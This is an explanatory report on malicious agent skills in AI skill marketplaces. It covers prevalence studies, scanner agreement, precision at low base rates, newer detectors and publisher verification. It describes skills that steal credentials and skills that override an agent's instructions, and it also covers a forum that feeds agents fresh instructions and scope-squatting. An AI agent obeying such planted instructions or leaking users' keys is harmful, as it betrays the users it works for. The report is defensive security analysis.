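Liu, Chen and colleagues made the most careful count of malicious skills by running suspicious ones to see what they did. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from the indexes skills.rest and SkillsMP. They used a program to search the files for 14 patterns, such as collecting passwords or sending data to an outside address, and a language model to check the instructions for attempts to override the user or hide something. This left 4,287 candidates.

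The team ran each candidate three to five times in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and keys, with a limit of 60 seconds. They recorded its network traffic, its use of files and its requests to the operating system. Of the candidates, 762 skills showed at least one warning sign, such as sending a fake key to an outside server. Two researchers then independently compared what each of these skills did with its description. The team counted a skill as malicious only if both researchers judged it at least probably malicious.

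The team confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with sensitive uses, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The marketplaces later removed all 157, which gives the team's judgement some outside support.

The true number is higher. When the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% turned out to be attacks they had missed. That suggests about 80 missed attacks among all the candidates, which would raise the share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers, meaning code or instructions that activate only under some condition that never arose during the test. If every candidate with a dormant trigger were malicious, the share would be about 4%. That is unlikely, because many ordinary programs have parts that run only in certain circumstances, but a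 60-second test can't rule it out. The team also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of its patterns.

One actor made 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, across 15 industries from finance to healthcare. All of them contained the same 26 lines of text saying that the skill never transmitted users' passwords, but the skill installed a program from the attacker's server.

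Liu, Chen and colleagues describe two patterns of attack. "Data Thieves", of which there were 110, fetched and ran outside code, usually to collect passwords and keys. "Agent Hijackers", of which there were 16, instead overrode the agent's instructions. One of these, AI Truthfulness Enforcer, posed as a safety tool and declared that nothing could bypass its rules. Eight skills used both techniques and 23 used neither. An odds ratio measures how strongly the two techniques go together:

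$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{8 \times 23}{110 \times 16} \approx 0.10$$

A value of 1 would mean the techniques were unrelated, so 0.10 means attackers who used one seldom used the other. However, much of this pattern comes from the one large actor, since at least 83 of its 85 skills ran outside code. If none of the 85 overrode the agent's instructions, the ratio among the remaining 72 skills would be about 0.4, which could easily be due to chance with so few skills. Both kinds of attack certainly exist, but it is less certain that attackers in general specialise in one or the other.

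The finding on where the harm is located is firmer. The team labelled 632 harmful or dangerous features in the 157 skills. Of these, 84.2% were in SKILL.md, which contains the skill's instructions, and only 8.5% were in scripts. Someone who inspects only the code before installing a skill would miss most of these features.

### The published figures compared

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) released ClawHub's verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026 in *ClawHub Security Signals*. The marketplace's automated review had labelled 206 of them malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 suspicious (37.8%).

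A suspicious verdict means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. A skill for controlling Roku television boxes got this verdict because it didn't fully disclose how it could receive commands, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had written it. Even a malicious verdict doesn't always mean that the skill endangers the person who installs it. ClawHub gave that verdict to a web-browsing skill that openly advertised ways to get past websites' bot checks. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation, decline to use the verdicts to measure how common malicious skills are, because a language model produced them.

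*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared the shares of skills that marketplaces' scanners flagged in early 2026. The shares were 46.8% at ClawHub, 23.0% at skills.sh and 6.0% at SkillsDirectory, another index. Scanners seldom flag the same skills, so these shares depend heavily on which scanners a marketplace uses.

| Share | What it counts | Skills | Where and when | Source |
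|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running the skill and by two reviewers | 157 of 98,380 | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
| 0.3% | "Malicious" verdicts from the registry's automated review | 206 of 67,453 | ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | Koc and colleagues |
| 0.9% | Malicious skills, confirmed by tests and manual review | 627 of 66,157 | ClawHub, 20 April 2026 | *From Instructions to Exploits* |
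| 1.9% | Malicious skills, confirmed by hand from an incomplete review | 76 of 3,984 | ClawHub, including removed skills, February 2026 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| 11.9% | Malicious skills found in a full audit | 341 of 2,857 | ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | Koi |
| 13.4% | At least one critical issue, according to a scanner | 534 of 3,984 | ClawHub, including removed skills, February 2026 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
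| 26.1% | At least one of 14 risky patterns, deliberate or careless | 8,126 of 31,132 | skills.rest and SkillsMP, December 2025 | *Agent Skills in the Wild* |
| 6.0% to 46.8% | Flags from the marketplaces' scanners | Varies | SkillsDirectory, skills.sh and ClawHub, early 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |

The largest gaps between estimates come from differences in definition. *Agent Skills in the Wild* and the behavioural study share several authors and drew on the same two indexes about a month apart, but the first reports 26.1% and the second 0.16%. The higher figure includes skills that only ask for more permissions than they need, or that don't fix the version of a library they use, which are common lapses in honest software. In a hand-labelled sample, 87% of the scanner's flags were correct, so detection errors can't explain the gap.

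The same paper classes 5.2% of skills as having high-severity patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the behavioural study, which confirmed malice in about one skill in 600. Some of the patterns also have legitimate uses, as when a password manager reads a file of credentials.

The two Snyk figures differ in much the same way. The 13.4% covers every skill in which Snyk's scanner found a critical issue. The most common critical issue was a suspicious download, found in 10.9% of skills. A download from an unfamiliar GitHub account can count as suspicious, even though many such accounts belong to honest developers. The 1.9% covers only the skills the team confirmed as malicious by hand. Since that review was incomplete, the real share of malicious skills in the collection was probably between the two figures.

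Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a skill that was risky without being malicious. The skill for Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, had agents return to the site every few hours for updated instructions, so whoever controlled the site could have given orders to the agents of its 1.5 million users.

The reported share of malicious items depends on the date nearly as much as on the definition of "malicious". Koi classed 11.9% of ClawHub's skills as malicious at the start of February and 7.7% two weeks later, and by the registry's own verdicts the share was 0.3% at the end of May. The methods differ, so these figures don't form an exact trend, but the share clearly fell both because ClawHub removed hundreds of malicious skills and because the number of other skills grew many times over. That growth can lower the percentage even while attackers publish more than before.

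The measured rate also depends on the registry. ClawHavoc's publishers uploaded directly to ClawHub, so Koi's 11.9% can't be assumed to hold for SkillsMP, which takes its listings from GitHub. Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but it compared them with all of ClawHub, so the difference may be due to popularity as much as to the site. However, popular skills on skills.sh were flagged at a similar rate to skills overall, with at least one scanner flagging 16.2% of those with more than 1,000 installs and 19.3% of all skills.

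A snapshot of a site can also understate how common malicious skills are, because it leaves out skills the site has already deleted, which are more likely to be malicious. *Agent Skills in the Wild* excluded 7,353 of the skills it first collected (17.3%) because their repositories had disappeared, and it warns that its figures may be too low as a result. Snyk avoided this problem by counting every skill that ClawHub had ever hosted. Snyk's method is better for studying attackers, but a snapshot is more relevant to someone choosing a skill today, who can't install the deleted ones.

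### What repository context changes

Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether flagged skills still look suspicious when viewed alongside the rest of their project. A skill that opens network connections and reads keys may look alarming on its own but ordinary in a well-documented project for managing cloud servers.

The team started with 8,153 cases that both Cisco's skill scanner and a GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as serious. Each case paired a skill with a repository that contained it. The team excluded ClawHub, whose skills lack a surrounding GitHub project, drew a random sample of 3,000 cases, and could copy the repositories for 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with the project's introduction and up to three of its other files. Of these 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

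The 0.52% is a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it isn't comparable to the percentages in the table. If that rate held for all 8,153 cases, about 42 would be suspicious, out of 238,180 distinct skills in the collection. This is strong evidence that most of these flags were false alarms. The check costs about a cent per skill.

The evidence that the cleared skills were safe is weaker. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and found them all harmless, but with so small a sample, the true share of harmful ones could still be as high as 15%. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also write a plausible project around a malicious skill. The FakeGit attackers had already done something similar with copied projects.

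### The figure an installer needs

A user who wants to know how likely a skill is to be malicious before installing it needs the share of malicious skills among those currently listed on the site they use. For ClawHub, the closest figure is 0.3%, but it dates from May and relies on automated verdicts that certainly missed some attacks. For the GitHub indexes, the closest figure is the behavioural study's 0.16%, or about 0.24% with an allowance for missed attacks. The chance is therefore probably below 1% at most times, but it was about 12% on ClawHub at the start of February. The 26.1% figure instead measures how many skills have weaknesses that somebody else might exploit.

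The more skills a person installs, the more likely they are to get a malicious one. If 0.3% of skills are malicious and someone installs 30 at random, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.997³⁰, or about 8.6%.

Because people don't install skills at random, the malicious share of listings can differ from the malicious share of installations. In a hypothetical registry with 10,000 skills and a million installations, 100 malicious skills would make up 1% of the listings. If each had ten installations, they would account for 0.1% of all installations. If one of them reached the top of the download chart and got 20,000, that share would rise to about 2.1%, with the same listings.

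ClawHavoc's many near-identical listings raised the malicious share of ClawHub without necessarily reaching many more people. A few publishers with many listings can distort the other figures too. *Beyond Maliciousness* found an average of 4.1 listings per publisher in its SkillsMP sample and 1.7 in its ClawHub sample, so one careless or dishonest publisher can add several bad listings.

None of these studies measures the share of installations that are malicious, which would require trustworthy install counts for each malicious skill. The risk varies with what people look for. In early February, somebody searching ClawHub for a cryptocurrency wallet tracker was probably far more likely to come across a malicious skill than somebody searching for a way to rename invoices.

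## Scanning and review before listing

A marketplace can check an item once before listing it, so that thousands of people don't have to check it themselves. ClawHub does this with scanners, which are programs that look for suspicious features, and a language model that assesses their findings. OpenClaw has described the process in detail and released the results for 67,453 skills. The scanners rarely flagged the same skills, and most of the skills they flagged were probably harmless.

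### ClawHub's process in May 2026

Koc and colleagues describe the process ClawHub used at the end of May, which produced the released results. Suppose Ines submits a new version of invoice-renamer. ClawHub sends the files to three scanners, and a language model then reviews their findings.

VirusTotal checks the files with about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. When ClawHub added this step in February, OpenClaw said that ClawHub packs a skill's files into a ZIP archive and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. If VirusTotal already has an analysis for that hash, ClawHub gets the result immediately. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive for a new scan, which includes an analysis by Google's Gemini model. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware and web addresses with a bad reputation, but it isn't designed to judge whether a skill requests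 more access than it needs.

ClawHub's static analysis checks a skill's text and code against fixed rules without running the code. Its most common findings were dangerous commands (1,428 skills), code that reads credentials (1,298), and passwords or keys that the publisher had left in the files (1,219). The rules are fast and consistent, but a match doesn't show why a skill reads a password. Some findings also have little to do with the installer's safety, since a key left in the files mainly endangers its owner.

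SkillSpector, a scanner made by NVIDIA, combines rules with a language model. It checks a skill's instructions, metadata and declared capabilities for hidden instructions, excessive access, and differences between the skill's described and actual behavior. Its findings can't block a skill on their own.

The last step is ClawScan, in which a Codex agent running GPT-5.5 reviews the scanners' findings along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. The agent labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious and writes a skill card. According to OpenClaw, the card lists who published the skill, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. ClawHub verifies these details instead of copying them from the publisher's description.

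| Step | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses | Excessive access and undisclosed behaviour |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code | The purpose of an action, and whether the user expects it |
| SkillSpector | Instructions, metadata and declared capabilities | Known malware, some bundled code, and behaviour when the skill runs |
| ClawScan | The skill, the scanners' findings and the skill's history | Behaviour when the skill runs |

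Scan results can differ, as they did for Clawhub Publish Security, a skill that searches a folder for passwords and other secrets so that a publisher can remove them before uploading a skill. On 7 May, ClawHub reported that it had passed VirusTotal's scan and that the static rules had found nothing suspicious, but ClawScan marked it for review. ClawHub (2026) explained that the skill could read private files if run on the wrong folder, and that it printed any secrets it found, which might then end up in a log. These results are compatible because a skill can be free of malware and still expose a careless user's passwords.

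### How the process has changed

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now lists SkillSpector, ClawScan's risk analysis, and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. A.I.G looks for vulnerabilities in a skill's instructions and passes its findings to ClawScan, but it can't block a skill on its own. The current version of A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent releases a fix. That rule will inconvenience some honest publishers, but it is safer than listing skills with files that a scanner couldn't read.

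VirusTotal's current role is unclear. One copy of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* doesn't list it, but another still includes it as a source of supporting information. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the documentation for an open-source version of the tool, described ClawHub's production setup in July as SkillSpector, static rules and GPT-5.5. Dropping VirusTotal would be a significant change, because it flagged 150 of the 206 skills that received a malicious verdict in the May data.

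The labels have changed too. A listing now shows Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, or Pending or Error if no audit has been completed. A separate risk level of low, medium or high shows how much power the skill has when used as intended. A skill that posts to a user's social media account might get Review and medium risk even if it does exactly what it promises. This is more informative than the "suspicious" verdict used in May, which covered more than a third of the registry and didn't distinguish powerful skills from badly documented ones.

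OpenClaw says that every skill passes these checks before publication. However, *Beyond Maliciousness*, the study of 6,309 listings, found no mention in ClawHub's documentation of a mandatory review before publication. The Pending label also suggests that people can sometimes see a listing before its audit is complete. Tom should therefore check that a skill's audit has finished rather than assume that every visible skill has passed.

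### How often the scanners agreed

Koc and colleagues found that at least one of three scanners flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills (52.8%). All three flagged only 468 (0.69%), and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from just one scanner.

| Flagged by | All skills | Clean | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.75% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.57% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
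| SkillSpector | 48.71% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| No scanner | 47.2% | 63.4% | 20.9% | 24.3% |

Koc and colleagues measured the overlap between two scanners by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. Static analysis and SkillSpector had the largest overlap, at 10.4%. Both flagged 3,511 of the 33,779 skills that at least one flagged.

Some overlap would occur even if the scanners flagged skills at random. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

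$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of skills on which the two scanners agree, whether both flag the skill or neither does. $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags skills. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Static analysis and SkillSpector agreed on 55.1% of skills, against 51.1% expected by chance, so kappa is (0.551 − 0.511) ÷ (1 − 0.511), or about 0.08.

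However, both measures are bound to be low when one scanner flags far more skills than the other. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, while static analysis flagged 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did, the overlap would have been 4,434 ÷ 32,856, or 13.5%. The table compares each overlap with its highest possible value.

| Pair | Flagged by both | Overlap | Highest possible overlap | Kappa |
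|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 6.5% | 84.9% | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 15.9% | 0.045 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13.5% | 0.082 |

SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so the two agreed more than their 10.4% overlap suggests. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, so their low overlap reflects a real difference in what they flag. Both flagged the same 586 skills, compared with about 343 expected by chance.

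These scanners look for different problems, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that they are bad. But it makes a pass from one scanner a poor reason to dismiss a warning from another.

### What the malicious verdicts can show

Koc and colleagues measure how often the scanners agree rather than how often they are right, because the verdicts came from a language model, not people. ClawScan also takes the scanners' findings as input, so its verdict can't independently confirm them. Some skills have a human-verified malicious label, but the first release of the dataset omits those labels.

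This makes one of the study's more surprising results hard to interpret. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, 50 (24.3%) had no flag from any scanner. ClawScan based those verdicts on other evidence, such as where the skill came from and its moderation history. The released data can't show whether all 50 were malicious or some were harmless.

SkillSpector's low score on malicious skills (6.8%) is also misleading, because it mostly reflects missing results. Of the 206 malicious skills, 192 have no SkillSpector result, and SkillSpector flagged all 14 of the others. Koc and colleagues report the missing results but attribute the low score mainly to SkillSpector's focus on instructions and access, since much malware is in bundled code. With so many results missing, the score is almost no evidence of how well SkillSpector recognises malicious skills.

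### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 0.3% of the 67,453 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. These accuracy figures are assumed, and fairly generous. The scanner would catch 192 of the roughly 202 malicious skills, but it would also flag about 3,360 of the 67,251 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 18 would be correct.

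The share of flags that are correct is the scanner's *precision*. If $b$ is the share of skills that are malicious, $s$ is the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless skills that it flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}$$

Catching every malicious skill would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, because the scanner would still raise 3,360 false flags alongside 202 correct ones. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the scanner flagged only 0.3% of harmless skills, about half of its flags would be correct.

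The result also depends on the share of skills that are malicious. At the start of February, Koi judged 11.9% of ClawHub's skills to be malicious. At that share, about 72% of the skills flagged by the same scanner would be malicious. A registry could sensibly block every flagged skill during an attack like that and return to reviewing them individually afterwards.

A pass from this hypothetical scanner would be more informative than a flag. About 63,900 skills would pass, ten of them malicious, so the chance that a skill is malicious would fall from one in 333 before the scan to about one in 6,300 after a pass.

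Requiring two scanners to agree would reduce false alarms. If two such scanners made their mistakes independently, both would flag about 183 malicious skills and 168 harmless ones, so just over half of the shared flags would be correct. This rule would miss about 20 malicious skills, compared with ten for a single scanner. The scanners' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however, because both could flag the same harmless skill, such as a password manager.

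ClawHub's data give a rougher check on the calculation. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 156 (about one in 228) received a malicious verdict. Many of the other flags were accurate warnings about powerful or badly documented skills, but blocking every flagged skill would remove more than half the catalogue.

Determined attackers can also get malicious skills past scanners, as Unit 42 confirmed by finding five that ClawHub hadn't blocked.

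### Static rules and sandboxes in practice

A small company called Workloft measured false alarms on the items its own agents use. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (2026), Alfred and Bob ran SkillSpector without its language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read all 276 findings rated high or critical and found nothing malicious. Seven findings correctly identified broad permissions or poor handling of credentials, and the other 269 were false alarms. Some came from documentation and test files, and others from security tools that contained the patterns they were meant to block.

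If Workloft had rejected every item with a high or critical finding, it would have rejected 41 of the 107 items. Many of the items were its own work, so there were probably few or no attacks to find, and the test can't show how precise SkillSpector would be on a public marketplace. But it does show how much a small team might have to read under a strict rule.

Running a skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the skill does, can reduce the share of flags that are false alarms. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues described earlier, the team confirmed that 3.7% of the skills flagged by static rules and a language model were malicious. Among the flagged skills that also showed a warning sign when run, the share was more than five times as high, at 20.6%, but about four out of five were still false alarms.

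*Beyond Maliciousness* compared static and sandbox checks on 6,309 listings, without using either method to choose candidates for the other. For the static check, a model read every file in each listing. For the sandbox check, an agent ran all but three of the listings, and a different model assessed the record of each run. The static check flagged 303 listings as threats and the sandbox check flagged 44, with only 11 listings flagged by both.

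The study doesn't give a precision figure for either method, because people hadn't finished reviewing the flagged listings. The sandbox reported only three kinds of threat, and the team already knew that two of them produced false alarms. Sandbox runs also triggered only a small part of what the skills could do. Half of the listings appeared able to run shell commands, but the agent did so in only about one in twelve. A sandbox run that reports no threats is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

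The team checked for missed threats by reading 140 randomly chosen listings that the scanner had judged harmless, and found none. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.1%, or about 125 of the 5,971 listings judged harmless. That is a large number compared with the 338 listings the scanner flagged. When the team scanned 89 listings again, 84% got the same verdict. All of these figures come from Metano Labs, which makes the scanner.

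### Newer detectors

Researchers have tried to make scanners cheaper and more accurate by changing what the language model reads. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed for models small enough to run on an ordinary company's own computers, so confidential files stay in-house. Fixed programs first collect suspicious passages from the whole skill. The model then identifies the skill's purpose from SKILL.md and judges whether the suspicious behaviour fits it.

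On the SkillTrustBench test set, the full system caught 96.1% of malicious skills and flagged 5.0% of harmless ones. Without the step that identifies the purpose, it caught only 29.2% of malicious skills.

Ou and colleagues also tested several detectors on 157 malicious skills from the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues and 299 harmless ones. About a third of this test set is malicious, so the precision measured on it doesn't apply to a marketplace. The last column below estimates precision in a marketplace from the measured error rates, assuming that 0.3% of skills are malicious.

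| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Correct flags at a 0.3% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillLite | 73.7% | 4.8% | 1 in 23 |
| SkillWard | 7.1% | 0.3% | 1 in 15 |
| A.I.G | 87.3% | 16.7% | 1 in 65 |
| Skill Vetter | 89.2% | 23.8% | 1 in 90 |
| Cisco's scanner, with a language model | 81.5% | 26.4% | 1 in 109 |
| SkillSpector, with a language model | 20.9% | 20.7% | 1 in 330 |

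SkillWard has the best precision in the table, but it missed 93% of the malicious skills, and its false-alarm rate is based on a single false alarm. SkillSpector flagged malicious and harmless skills at almost the same rate in this test, so its flags barely helped tell them apart. It did much better on SkillTrustBench, where it caught 91.5% of malicious skills but also flagged 41.5% of harmless ones.

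These results probably understate what some of the detectors can do. To make the comparison fair to small models, the team ran most of the detectors on the small model that SkillLite uses, and ran SkillSpector on GPT-4.1-nano. A registry that uses a stronger model might get better results.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reduced the cost differently. When a language model reads text, its attention weights indicate how strongly it draws on each part. The team reasoned that a malicious instruction has to attract a model's attention to work. They had a very small model read each skill, then had a stronger model judge only the five passages that attracted the most attention.

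In a laboratory test on 141 skills, 21 of them malicious, the detector caught 11 of the malicious skills with no false alarms. The team then scanned 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh for an estimated $34 in fees for the stronger model. The detector flagged 359 skills. Two of the researchers reviewed these and judged 131 to be malicious, 80 to be tools openly meant for offensive security and 27 to be false alarms. They couldn't agree on the remaining 121.

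Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83%, excluding the disputed skills and the security tools. If all 359 flags count, the precision is between 36% and 70%, depending on how many of the disputed skills are malicious. Even 36% is far better than one in 18. The detector achieved this by flagging very few skills, and the team didn't review a sample of the unflagged ones, so nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed. The detector concentrates on instructions, so a registry would still need another way to check scripts.

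The team also reports that SkillSpector caught 20% of the malicious skills in a sample of 78, while their own detector caught 95%. The comparison favours their detector because the sample came from skills that it or a closely related method had flagged.

A third approach divides the work among several agents. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to look for malicious patterns, others to compare a skill's description with its code, and another to look for skills that might be dangerous together. For example, one skill might fetch text from an untrusted website and pass it to another that runs commands.

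They applied this system to ClawHub's 2,500 most-downloaded skills in March. It approved 9.9% with no findings and 59.8% with minor findings, and marked 30.4% as needing further review. The paper claims that over 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit, but that figure includes the skills approved with minor findings. The paper gives no error rates. In a separate test on 20 skills, the share approved ranged from 55% to 95% depending on which of eight language models ran the audit.

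Guo and colleagues also found that all 499 skills with a risky combination formed a single connected network. They linked any two skills that shared a type of risk, so a highly connected network was almost inevitable. Checking combinations is still sensible, because a registry that examines each skill alone can't detect such risks.

### Entry rules at other marketplaces

Other marketplaces vary in how much they check before listing an item. SkillsMP and skills.sh are indexes that don't require publishers to submit their skills. According to *Beyond Maliciousness*, SkillsMP's documentation describes an automated security scan that runs when someone installs a skill. At skills.sh, outside scanners provide audit results.

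When the official MCP registry opened in 2025, it left security scanning to the package registries that store the code and the sites that reuse its listings. By the end of 2025, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were both reviewing outside developers' submissions before adding them to their own directories.

| Marketplace | How an item gets listed | Security check |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsMP | The site finds it on GitHub | Automated scan at installation |
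| skills.sh | People install it with the site's tool | Audits by outside scanners |
| ClawHub | The publisher uploads it | Scanners and a language model |
| Official MCP registry, at its 2025 opening | The publisher submits its details | Left to other sites |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories, late 2025 | The developer applies | Company review |

Evidence on whether stricter rules lead to safer listings is limited. *Beyond Maliciousness* found signs of a threat in 6.6% of its SkillsMP sample and 3.6% of its ClawHub sample. But risky access, such as the ability to read credentials, was more common in the ClawHub sample (65.6%) than in the SkillsMP sample (39.0%). The paper concludes that "no gating policy is visible in these rates".

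That conclusion is reasonable, since the samples weren't designed for this comparison. The team chose listings by stars on one site and by downloads on the other. ClawHub's threat rate also fell from 6.3% to 3.6% when they added more of its skills. About a third of the listings with threat signs were openly presented as offensive security tools, which some marketplaces may deliberately allow. It is also unclear which site had the stricter rules, because the paper and OpenClaw describe ClawHub's checks differently.

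The scan by Etteib and colleagues doesn't show a clear pattern either. They confirmed that 0.08% of LobeHub's listings and 0.16% of ClawHub's were malicious, and found no confirmed cases among 2,512 from skills.sh. If skills.sh had the same rate as LobeHub, a sample of that size would still contain none about 13% of the time.

The number of malicious items listed on a marketplace is a poor measure of its review process, because it also depends on how many malicious items attackers submit. Suppose one marketplace receives 1,000 malicious skills and rejects 90% of them, while another receives 50 and rejects none. The first would list twice as many malicious skills as the second, despite its better checks. Marketplaces could provide better evidence by publishing how many submissions they reject and how many accepted ones later turn out to be malicious.

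### What human reviewers add

The same behaviour can be legitimate in one skill and abusive in another. Koc and colleagues describe a ClawHub skill called granola that uses the login on a person's computer to copy meeting notes into local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because the skill discloses what it does. Etteib and colleagues found a skill that was described as a secure backup for credentials and uploaded the user's private keys. A legitimate backup service might also upload private keys, but with the user's knowledge and to storage the user has chosen.

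A scanner that only looks for uploads or access to passwords will struggle to separate suspicious skills from clean ones. SkillSpector reported possible data theft at similar rates in skills that ClawScan judged clean (2.9%) and suspicious (3.9%). Its reports of dangerous code execution distinguished the two groups better, appearing in 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

A reviewer can ask whether the behaviour suits the skill's purpose, whether the description mentions it, and who receives the data. Language models now make similar judgements, but people can catch their mistakes and investigate facts that aren't in the files. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, one reviewer reported that a skill collected a fingerprint of the user's device. The lead reviewer checked and found that the supposed fingerprint was a random number generated on the user's machine.

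Human reviewers don't always reach a clear answer, though. The two reviewers in the attention study had three and five years of security experience, and they still disagreed on a third of the flagged skills after discussing them. A marketplace needs a policy for unresolved cases, especially for security tools that can be used for attack or defence.

Human review also takes a lot of time. OpenClaw reported that ClawHub runs its full set of checks on thousands of published versions every day. If there were 2,000 a day and each took 15 minutes to review, reading them all would take 500 hours, or the work of more than 60 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the 5% that an accurate scanner flagged would take about three reviewers. With a scanner that flagged 49%, as SkillSpector did in May, it would take about 30.

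*Beyond Maliciousness* suggests that reviewers start with dangerous combinations of access. In its sample, 628 of the 6,309 listings could read private data, take in untrusted content and send data out. If the same share applied to ClawHub's 85,000 skills, reviewers would have about 8,500 to read. At 15 minutes each, that would take one person roughly a year. A large registry could pay for that much work, but each new version of those skills would also need review.

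ClawHub combines automated checks with user reports and staff review. OpenClaw describes an automated signal as a reason to review an item, not as proof of abuse. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can hide a skill while it investigates a serious finding and restore it if the finding was a false alarm. A publisher whose version received a malicious verdict can download the scan results, correct the problem and submit a new version. These remedies matter to honest publishers because, with a base rate of 0.3%, they will receive most of the flags.

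## Publisher identity, signatures and changes after approval

A scan covers an item's files as they were at the time of the scan. Suppose invoice-renamer has passed ClawHub's checks and its listing shows a "verified" badge. Tom could take this to mean that the account belongs to Ines, that Ines wrote the skill, that the files he is about to install are the ones ClawHub checked, or that the skill is harmless. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

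### Four meanings of "verified"

Account ownership is fairly easy to check. A site can ask for a login, payment details, or a code placed on the publisher's website to prove control of it. A weak check shows very little. At the time of ClawHavoc, according to the identity-software company Auth0, a publisher on ClawHub needed only a week-old GitHub account, and a single attacker uploaded 354 malicious packages. Even a strict check shows only who controlled the account that day, so the badge will remain if somebody later steals the publisher's login.

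Authorship is harder to establish, because half of the SKILL.md files on GitHub are copies of others and nothing in a skill's folder shows who wrote it first. A stranger could publish Ines's skill from their own verified account. The best evidence that Ines wrote it is a link to the skill from a page she is known to control, along with a public history of its development. The history is only supporting evidence, because anyone recording a change in Git can enter any author name and date.

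Tom can check exactly whether he has the reviewed files. He can't check exactly whether they are harmless.

| Claim | Useful evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The account belongs to Ines | Login, payment details, proof of control over a website | Somebody may have taken over the account since |
| Ines wrote the skill | A link from her own site, a public development history | She may have copied it from someone else |
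| These are the reviewed files | A matching hash | The files may rely on outside content that has changed |
| The skill is harmless | Reading, scanning and running it | All of these methods miss some attacks |

### Names that look official

Many people skip this evidence and rely on the name. On npm, a package's name can begin with a scope, a prefix such as @openclaw/ that indicates which organisation published it, and only verified members of that organisation can publish under it. ClawHub uses the same style of name, but in June 2026 researchers at Manifold Security found that it hadn't reserved its own scopes for every package already on the site. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* reports that unrelated accounts owned 23 plugins that could run code under @openclaw and @clawhub.

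Manifold found no malicious code in the plugin versions it reviewed, according to VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*, so a malware scanner would have been right to pass them. The danger was that an owner could later add something harmful to a plugin that people had installed because it seemed to come from OpenClaw. Manifold reported the problem on 17 June. HEAL Security reports that by 19 June ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins and set up a process for disputing the use of a name. Disputes depend on somebody noticing the false name, so a registry also needs to check ownership when a publisher first uses a scope.

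Attackers can use look-alike names without a scope. ClawHavoc's publishers misspelled the name of ClawHub's own tool, and attackers on skills.sh gave copied skills names close to those of the originals. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* also describes hundreds of names that somebody had reserved with empty packages, apparently for future attacks. Because the packages are empty, scanners have nothing in them to examine.

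A registry can compare each new name with popular existing ones by counting how many characters differ. "Invoice-renamer" and "invoice-renamers", for example, differ by one. The names of two legitimate PDF tools might also differ by one, so a close match is a better reason to review a listing than to block it.

### Hashes and pinning

The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. To get a single hash for Ines's whole folder, a program can hash each file and then hash the list of names and results:

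$$H = h\big(n_1, h(f_1), n_2, h(f_2), \dots, n_k, h(f_k)\big)$$

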